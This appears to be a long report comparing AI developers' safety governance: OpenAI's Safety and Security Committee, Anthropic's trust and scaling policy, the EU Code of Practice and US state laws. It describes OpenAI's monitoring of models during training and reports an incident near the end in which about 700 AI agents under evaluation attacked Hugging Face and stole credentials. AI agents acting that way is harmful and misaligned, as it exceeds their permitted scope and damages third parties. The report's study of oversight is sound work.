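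What the approval right requires is less clear. If the company needs the SSC's approval before each important launch, a slow or divided committee blocks the launch, but if the committee only has the right to object, a slow committee lets it through. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with OpenAI's earlier practice and leaves the details to the contract, which OpenAI must give to the Attorney General but need not publish. The explicit power to halt also concerns releases. The SSC oversees development as well, so it may be able to stop training or internal use, but neither document says so as plainly.

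Kolter described the power more modestly in an interview reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), saying, for example, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He thought the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a launch or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

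That silence makes it hard to answer critics such as Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory, since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, though it hardly helps OpenAI's case. A committee that never uses its veto might still lead managers to fix problems before it sees them, but outsiders can't distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything.

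The conditions give the SSC support from outside the company, which Anthropic's safety officer lacks. The Foundation must notify California in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about the memorandum. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the Attorney General's written consent. Senior managers must also be available to meet with his office every quarter.

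Even so, an attorney general is a poor substitute for the FAA. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review corporate matters such as a change of control, but not to examine a model. He gets at least 21 days' notice of those matters, but the memorandum sets no notice period for a change to the SSC's powers. The Foundation also keeps its control only as long as it holds a special class of stock, and its own directors decide whether to give that stock up.

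### Who sits on the SSC, and what it can draw on

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, which Kolter still chairs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If no earlier members have left, the SSC now consists of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

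In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wanted the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that is hard to apply to a committee whose proceedings are confidential.

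Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a second member who, like Kolter, will observe the company's board but not sit on it. Before he joined, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano is the second. California's condition refers to a "current" director in addition to Kolter, so it may also require one of the directors serving in October 2025 to leave the company's board.

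The overlap weakens the separation between the two organisations. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman may review a launch for the Foundation on the same day that they discuss the company's revenue as its directors. Altman also sits on both boards. Directors who sit on both must take annual training in their duties to each, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. The Foundation also held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed, so a long delay to an important model could reduce the money it has for charity.

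The SSC has no published budget or permanent staff of its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The California memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, models and research without charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This clause is meant to support the Foundation's mission and does not mention the SSC's reviews. If it covers them, the SSC could have the company's engineers retest a model before a launch instead of hiring staff to do it, but those engineers' careers depend on the company.

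### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

The LTBT's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, which supervises the chief executive. It does so through Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. The trust does not review models before launch. The trustees, now chaired by the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, have no stake in the company. Under the trust's original 2023 design, they choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace a trustee who opposes him. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

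Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows that its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that they cast these votes through a single share, as a majority of the seven decides. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster launches. It also gives the chief executive and his fellow co-founders a great deal of influence over the company that the trust is supposed to check.

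In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of stock with votes on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The 2023 design already allowed a way around the trustees, since a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement.

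Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former White House official.

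### What the trust may do under the RSP

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives the trust some narrower powers of its own. The table compares them with the board's.

| Matter | The board's part | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers' risks | Must approve | Must approve |
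| Plans for training, evaluations and safeguards | No regular briefing specified | Regular briefings |
| An external review of a Risk Report | No stated power to request one | May request one |
| The choice of external reviewers | Consulted | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Consulted |
| Reports that someone may have broken the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | None stated |

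Ordinarily, the board and the trust learn of the decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. They also receive the internal feedback on the report, which is valuable because it may include objections that the executives rejected. But the policy doesn't require the executives to wait for a response, so a launch could begin before the trustees have finished reading.

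When the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so either can block the report by doing nothing. A veto is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a competitor that seems worse.

The weakness is that the policy does not specify who decides when the veto applies. Anthropic must analyse its competitors whenever it considers the industry's risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk, but it needs the two approvals only if the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role". The two executives who would otherwise decide alone probably make that judgement first. They could describe the comparison with competitors as a supporting point and inform the trust afterwards. The trustees could object after seeing the report, but the decision would already have been made.

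External review has a similar timing problem. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and their 30 days for comments start only then. The company eventually wants the review completed before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, the trustees may have to approve a report that relies on marginal risk before reading an independent opinion of it. The trust also has no vote on changes to the policy, so the board could remove these powers after only consulting the trust. The trustees' best protection against this is their power to elect most of the board.

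In a dispute two days before a launch, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the stronger body because it can order the company to stop. Anthropic's trustees would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or elect new ones, and the board would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. This process might work in a disagreement lasting months.

Anthropic's trust might also run into the difficulty that OpenAI's directors met in 2023. As Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel argued that directors chosen by the trust also have legal duties to stockholders, and that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He may have overstated the legal obstacle, since directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against profit. The practical obstacle is more serious, because directors who dismissed one of the seven co-founders would have to consider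 whether the other six, and much of the staff, would leave too. According to The Straits Times, the co-founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since.

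## Legal duties to assign responsibility for AI risk

Anthropic created its trust voluntarily, and OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee before two attorneys general made it a condition of the company's restructuring. Lawmakers have also begun to require AI developers to assign responsibility for severe risks. The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ("the Code"), whose Commitment 8 divides responsibility among several roles. American state laws are much less specific, and a White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

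### The legal status of the Code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four main duties: evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models against cyber and physical attacks. These duties don't specify who inside the company does the work, but the Code of Practice does. CSET considers the Code's safety and security chapter as a whole far more demanding than current industry practice.

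Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not immunity, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign, joining Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in supporting the Code, according to PPC Land.

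The Commission could not enforce these duties at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls start on 2 August 2026, and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 there had been little time to test how anyone had allocated responsibility.

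### Four responsibilities and who may hold them

Commitment 8 has three parts: defining responsibilities (Measure 8.1), allocating resources (Measure 8.2) and promoting a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define who does what "across all levels of the organisation". It has to cover at least four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
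- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, running those processes and handling the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping with the processes and watching how well they work.
- Assurance means giving the people who oversee the company evidence, internal and where appropriate external, that the processes are adequate.

The company distributes these responsibilities across five levels. The top two make up the management body, the Code's term for a company's highest governing level. Its supervisory function oversees the company's managers, and its executive function sets strategy and runs the company from day to day. Depending on national law, these may be two separate boards or different people on the same one. An independent council may take the place of the supervisory function. Below the management body are the operational teams, followed by internal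 and external assurance providers, such as an audit department or an outside auditor, if the company has them.

The allocation of responsibility only has to suit the company's structure and complexity, so very different arrangements could comply. For companies that want more certainty, the Code sets out four conditions. A company that meets all four, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

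| Responsibility | Who holds it, if the presumption is to apply | Version for small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One member of the supervisory function may hold most of it |
| Ownership | Suitable executives who also run core business that may create systemic risk, such as the head of research or of product, with operational managers under them | No separate version |
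| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for that core business | At least one individual in the executive function |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or similar, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent and by outside assurance as appropriate | The supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself |

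The Code expressly separates only one of these roles from the core business. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk. The owners of the risk, however, must be responsible for such activities, presumably because the head of a product, unlike an outsider, can change it.

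Even this separation is required only for the presumption. A company could give both jobs to one executive, but it would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that the arrangement suits its structure.

The condition matters for Anthropic because Jared Kaplan was its chief science officer when he became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under the Code, a chief science officer responsible for research could own the risk but could not be the executive who monitors it. To rely on the presumption, Anthropic needs another executive for that job. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) probably does much of the supporting and monitoring, but at least one executive with no core business to run must also be responsible for that work.

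The monitoring executive should be hard to ignore, but the Code gives this person no right to stop a launch. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development or a launch only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Measure 8.1 does not assign that decision to any of the four roles. The definitions do not assign it either, because a safety framework or model report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require.

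Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company supplies an interim one without delay. The AI Office can therefore read why a company considered a launch safe, but the company can launch without waiting for its reply.

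### Resources, including computing power

Measure 8.2 requires the management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The allocation must include:

1. human resources
2. financial resources
3. access to information and knowledge
4. computational resources

American aviation rules mention only money and staff, but even a well-funded safety team can't test a model if every suitable chip is being used to train the next one. Access to information also matters, because an executive can't monitor a risk if the product team withholds the test results.

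The measure is also better in one respect than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because under the Code whoever holds one of the four responsibilities should receive resources to carry it out. The RSP requires the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to oversee the allocation of resources but does not provide the officer with any.

However, a chief risk officer who receives resources may not control them. Suppose the chief risk officer needs a thousand chips for a week to repeat a test, and the head of research wants them for a training run. The chief risk officer can complain that the allocation is not appropriate, and the management body has to oversee how the company settles the dispute. But the Code sets no minimum amount and doesn't specify whose request takes priority. If the head of research controls the chips, the test may have to wait. In a similar dispute at an airline,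 the accountable executive could reassign the resources.

Measure 8.3, on risk culture, supports the other two. Its examples of a healthy culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. These are indicators, so a company may show a healthy culture in other ways.

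### What aviation concentrates and the Code distributes

The Code divides among several people and bodies the functions that aviation gives to one accountable executive.

| Function | US aviation rules | The Code, if the company relies on the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Final say on going ahead | Accountable executive | Not assigned to any of the four roles |
| Money, staff and equipment | Accountable executive controls money and staff | Management bodies oversee the allocation |
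| Managing risks in each area | Process owners and other managers | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Safety manager, who reports to the accountable executive | An executive with no responsibility for the core business |
| Oversight from above | No task for the board | A board committee or independent body |
| Assurance | The airline's own audits, which feed the executive's reviews | A head of audit or similar, who informs the oversight body |
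| Ultimate responsibility | Accountable executive | No individual |

The Code does not require any one person to answer for all of a company's AI risk. A company could choose to make its chief executive the owner of the risks of all its models, since he is ultimately responsible for research and products, and could publicly make him answerable for everything. If it follows the Code's own examples, the head of research and the head of product each own some of the risk, and their common superior may own none.

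The Code is better than aviation rules at getting bad news past the top manager. Under the Code, whoever provides assurance informs the supervisory function or an independent body, so a committee of directors should have a source of information besides the executives it supervises. An American airline's safety manager has no formal way to report past the top manager.

The Code's division of responsibility may not show who made a decision. If a company launched a model with faulty classifiers, the head of product would have managed the risk, the chief risk officer would have monitored it, the head of audit would have confirmed that staff followed the procedures, and the committee would have overseen them all. They could each have done the job the Code describes, and an investigator would still have to work out who approved the launch, much as Charles Haddon-Cave had to reconstruct responsibility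 for the loss of the Nimrod.

### What signatories have published about their own allocation

Measure 1.1 requires each signatory's safety framework to describe how it has allocated responsibility. The AI Office gets the complete text, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. Outsiders can therefore check little, and a public document without names doesn't prove that a company has broken the Code, since the names may be in the AI Office's version.

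OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary for the EU and as the company's framework under Californian law. Its section on responsibility names two companies but no people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

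This covers one of the four responsibilities reasonably clearly. For the others, the section refers to internal governance practices, legal and compliance reviews, and the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a designee decides on launches. So the directors in Ireland oversee the risk for the EU, while the chief executive of the wider group or his designee accepts it.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not specify whether the Irish board can stop a launch. As directors of the EU provider, its members could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe. That would be a considerable power, but it would not stop training, internal use or a launch elsewhere. They also probably couldn't get a dangerous model fixed without the rest of the group, which presumably employs most of the engineers and controls the computers.

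OpenAI is more specific about who may propose changes to the document. They include the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the company's executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but neither is explicitly required to approve them. Any of these officers might hold one of the Code's four responsibilities, but the right to propose changes doesn't show who holds which.

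Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is even vaguer. Its governance section is three sentences long. Google describes its structure as well established and comprehensive, with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", a phrase very close to the Code's. The section names no person, job title or committee. The only specifics are legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems.

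Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. For a model that has reached one of Google's capability levels, this function must find the residual risk acceptable before a launch, or before an internal use that could enable severe harm. It may also allow a small release to trusted testers without a full assessment of the model's critical capabilities.

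In the February 2025 version, Google named three councils as examples of the bodies that would approve its response plans. Google lists a description of its internal governance structure among the additions in the 2026 version, but readers learn less from it about who might decide than they did from the examples. The councils may well still do the same work.

Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with Californian law "and other regulatory requirements", and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The announcement describes how the compliance framework covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and safety incidents. It does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer or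 any other responsible person.

Of the three companies, Anthropic describes its safety officer's role in the most detail, but only in the voluntary document. If the compliance framework leaves out the RSO, Anthropic could bypass the officer without violating the document that regulators use. If the framework gives the RSO the same duties, they become a legal commitment in California.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared AI companies' risk governance in November 2025 and found no public safety framework for three of them.

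*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each scored 25%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so a developer with an effective but unpublished risk officer would still score badly. They also predate the 2026 documents from Google and OpenAI, though it isn't clear that either would score much higher for having a risk officer.

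### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices the developer uses to make sure it carries out its processes. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to launch a model or use it extensively inside the company.

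The law does not specify who makes those decisions, and it does not require a developer to name an executive, give one control of a budget or create a board committee. Its closest provision to a duty for senior people concerns whistleblowers. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on these risks, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

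SB 53 may even discourage companies from being specific. If a developer's framework says that a named officer will approve every launch, the developer violates it by launching without that approval, but a commitment to leave the decision to an appropriate function is very hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation.

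Developers can also change their commitments. California requires them to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a justification explains why a framework changed but doesn't list the changes. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' accounts of their revisions. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. They left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

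These rates depend heavily on how one counts a change. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the rates are best treated as estimates. The problem is easy to see at Anthropic, which publishes a list of changes for four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them. Outsiders therefore can't check the list by comparing the versions. If a company removed a safety officer's power in such a revision, the public might not find out.

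New York came closer to requiring a named role. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate, in their safety protocols, senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that made it more like California's law. It is unconfirmed whether the amended act keeps this duty. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

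The duty was modest even in the bill's original form. "Senior personnel" could be several people, and they were responsible for compliance with the act, not for the safety of the models. The bill didn't require them to control money, staff or computing power, or to have a say in launches, so a general counsel could have filled the role. But the duty would have given the state a person to contact, which California doesn't have.

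Employees may also have less protection in New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found whistleblower protections in most of the rules it examined but not in RAISE. An evaluator who thinks the responsible people are ignoring a risk would then have to rely on other laws for protection when reporting it outside the company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports from that month. The committee resembles the Code's oversight role, and the auditor resembles its assurance role. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the two-member safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board may already satisfy part of the accord. A board committee can supervise the managers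 who decide on launches, but having one doesn't establish which manager decides. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores it faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty.

### Penalties for companies and individuals

The fines in these laws fall on the companies.

| Rules | What they require on governance | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code as a way to comply | Signatories allocate four responsibilities and the resources for them | The provider | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
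| California, SB 53 | A description of internal governance practices, which the developer must follow | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Duty to designate senior personnel in the 2025 bill, unconfirmed in the final text | The developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | A board committee, among other measures | Nobody | None |

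The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, whose governance duties and penalties are unconfirmed.

In the EU, the fine is for breaking the AI Act. A signatory that neglects Commitment 8 has not automatically broken the Act, but it loses one way of showing that it complies. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A million dollars is very little for a large developer such as OpenAI, which was worth about $500 billion at its restructuring, judging by the value of the Foundation's stake. Several violations at once would cost more. The EU's maximum fine is far more serious because it grows with the company.

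An executive who approves a dangerous launch would therefore not pay any of these fines personally. General laws, such as those against fraud, could still apply to someone who lied about a model's safety. The American SMS rule has no personal fines for the accountable executive either, so their absence does not by itself distinguish AI from aviation. But India's regulator knew to send a warning to IndiGo's accountable manager, whereas a regulator would struggle to tell from the published AI frameworks whom to warn. OpenAI's framework would point it to the directors of an Irish subsidiary, and Google's to an unnamed governance function.

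The Commission's power to order a recall is the nearest equivalent to grounding an aircraft, and the Commission can use it without finding the right person. This power could make the Irish directors' oversight very important, because their company is the EU provider and would probably receive the order. But the Commission would be acting on a model already in use, after somebody in the company had decided the risk was acceptable.

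## Who has controlled resources and launches at AI developers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for safety reasons, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to launch. These decisions make it possible to compare the companies' actions with the powers they have set out in writing, but doing so is difficult because the companies usually announce decisions as "we" without naming the person who made them.

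Some of the best evidence comes instead from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI or sat on its board testified at the trial in May 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the testimony is useful regardless of the outcome.

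### Computing power for safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's two leaders were unusually senior. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, and Jan Leike already led its alignment research.

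In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time.

It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because it set no timetable and could in theory have delivered most of the computing power in the later years. But after less than a year, it dissolved the team that was supposed to receive that computing power. The pledge was also less generous than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it had in 2023 and how much the team used.

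Sutskever and Leike could ask for chips, but other people decided whether they got them. An accountable executive in their position could have taken the chips from another project.

Another 20% figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which describes a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Detectors that use little computing power check everything a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. This is a sizeable addition, but it is a share of those models' computing power and not of the company's total.

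OpenAI requires the monitoring for any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, whenever it evaluates the model or trains it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). This is probably a better way to provide computing power for safety than the 2023 pledge, because each training run or evaluation has to include the monitoring, so a safety team doesn't have to compete for chips every time. However, whoever made the rule can presumably relax it, and OpenAI doesn't say who that is.

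### Safety teams and engineers

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied to the technology site TNW that the company had disbanded the team, and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW noted in an update to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject.

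Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for repeating the report. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic in February, and he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. The company and the newspaper therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether what remains is still a team.

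The change of leadership matters more to the question of authority than the word "disbanded" does. The head of preparedness is one of the officers who may propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework, and Scandinaro held the post for about five months. According to the newsletter Obsolete, an earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down quietly and announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern at the company. Someone above these people could evidently reassign the work, and OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval, whereas an EU airline might have needed it.

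TNW warned that after the reorganisation no single team had a complete view of the risks. It also gave the counterargument that risk specialists who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner than a central team whose warnings are filed and not acted on. An airline tries to get both advantages, with a safety manager who compares reports from every department. Jain may now do this at OpenAI.

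Under the old structure, a named team only supplied evidence to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive. TNW overstated the team's role when it wrote that the team "owned" the decision that a model had become dangerous.

Before this reorganisation, OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams. In February 2026 it confirmed that it had also disbanded a mission alignment team and moved its members to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in May that other teams had taken over some of the earlier teams' research. He estimated that about 200 people worked on safety, according to the trial notes of Lopatto and Field (2026). A company can therefore employ many safety staff without giving any of their managers a secure budget.

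Anthropic, by contrast, reportedly transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. If the figure is right, this is a large sacrifice of product development, although customers also value reliability. The company's policy doesn't give the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the power to order such a transfer, so an executive who controls the product teams probably made the decision.

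The SSC seems to have the fewest resources of all. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations, but still had no chief executive of its own. The campaign doubts that a committee of part-time directors can supervise the company's safety decisions without dedicated staff.

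None of these accounts shows a named safety officer or committee in control of a budget.

### GPT-4 in India

The oldest disputed launch involved both Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

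Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she was concerned because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes.

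Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised The New Yorker's investigation of the episode. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Madhyamam also reported that nobody had disclosed the deployment to OpenAI's leadership at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff. If the report is right, it also affects how one judges Altman, because he could not have told the directors about a test he didn't know of.

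Microsoft changed its account of whether its chat tests in India used GPT-4. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later denied to The New York Times that the tests had used GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that they had used it. Microsoft had also told the British government that GPT-4 went through the joint review. That may be true, since the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian tests and before the general launch.

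The case is the clearest example of a company bypassing a named safety body. The safety board was formally required to review the model first, but Microsoft controlled Bing and could switch the model on without that review. There is no sign that Microsoft was penalized for doing so. According to TechCrunch, the incident was one of the reasons OpenAI's directors briefly removed Altman in 2023. McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence in the information they received about the business they were supposed to oversee.

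Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, similarly alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the allegation. The dismissal of Musk's claims about OpenAI's turn towards profit doesn't settle whether the review took place.

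### Two delays requested by the Safety and Security Committee

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a launch. Six months later he said under oath that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. On many others, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony in its September update and adds that Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

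This is the best evidence that a named safety body at an AI developer has delayed a launch. The committee is separate from the company's management and used a written power, and OpenAI complied. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee normally examines important models before launch, not only when someone complains.

In his testimony, Kolter didn't identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the delays were expensive or improved safety. Lying under oath is a crime, but Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, so he had a reason to present the committee as effective.

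The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the SSC, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept, such as a week to finish a test. Managers would find it harder to accept a delay of several months to a model that OpenAI needed to keep up with a competitor.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident during testing. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers and stole internal credentials. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

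The company had missed earlier chances to stop. Not For Private Gain collected the dates from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the server and resumed its cyber evaluations.

These decisions were more important than most launch decisions, yet people handling an incident seem to have made at least the first. It isn't known whether anyone told the SSC. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

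After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on its research computers in any setting where the models could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before.

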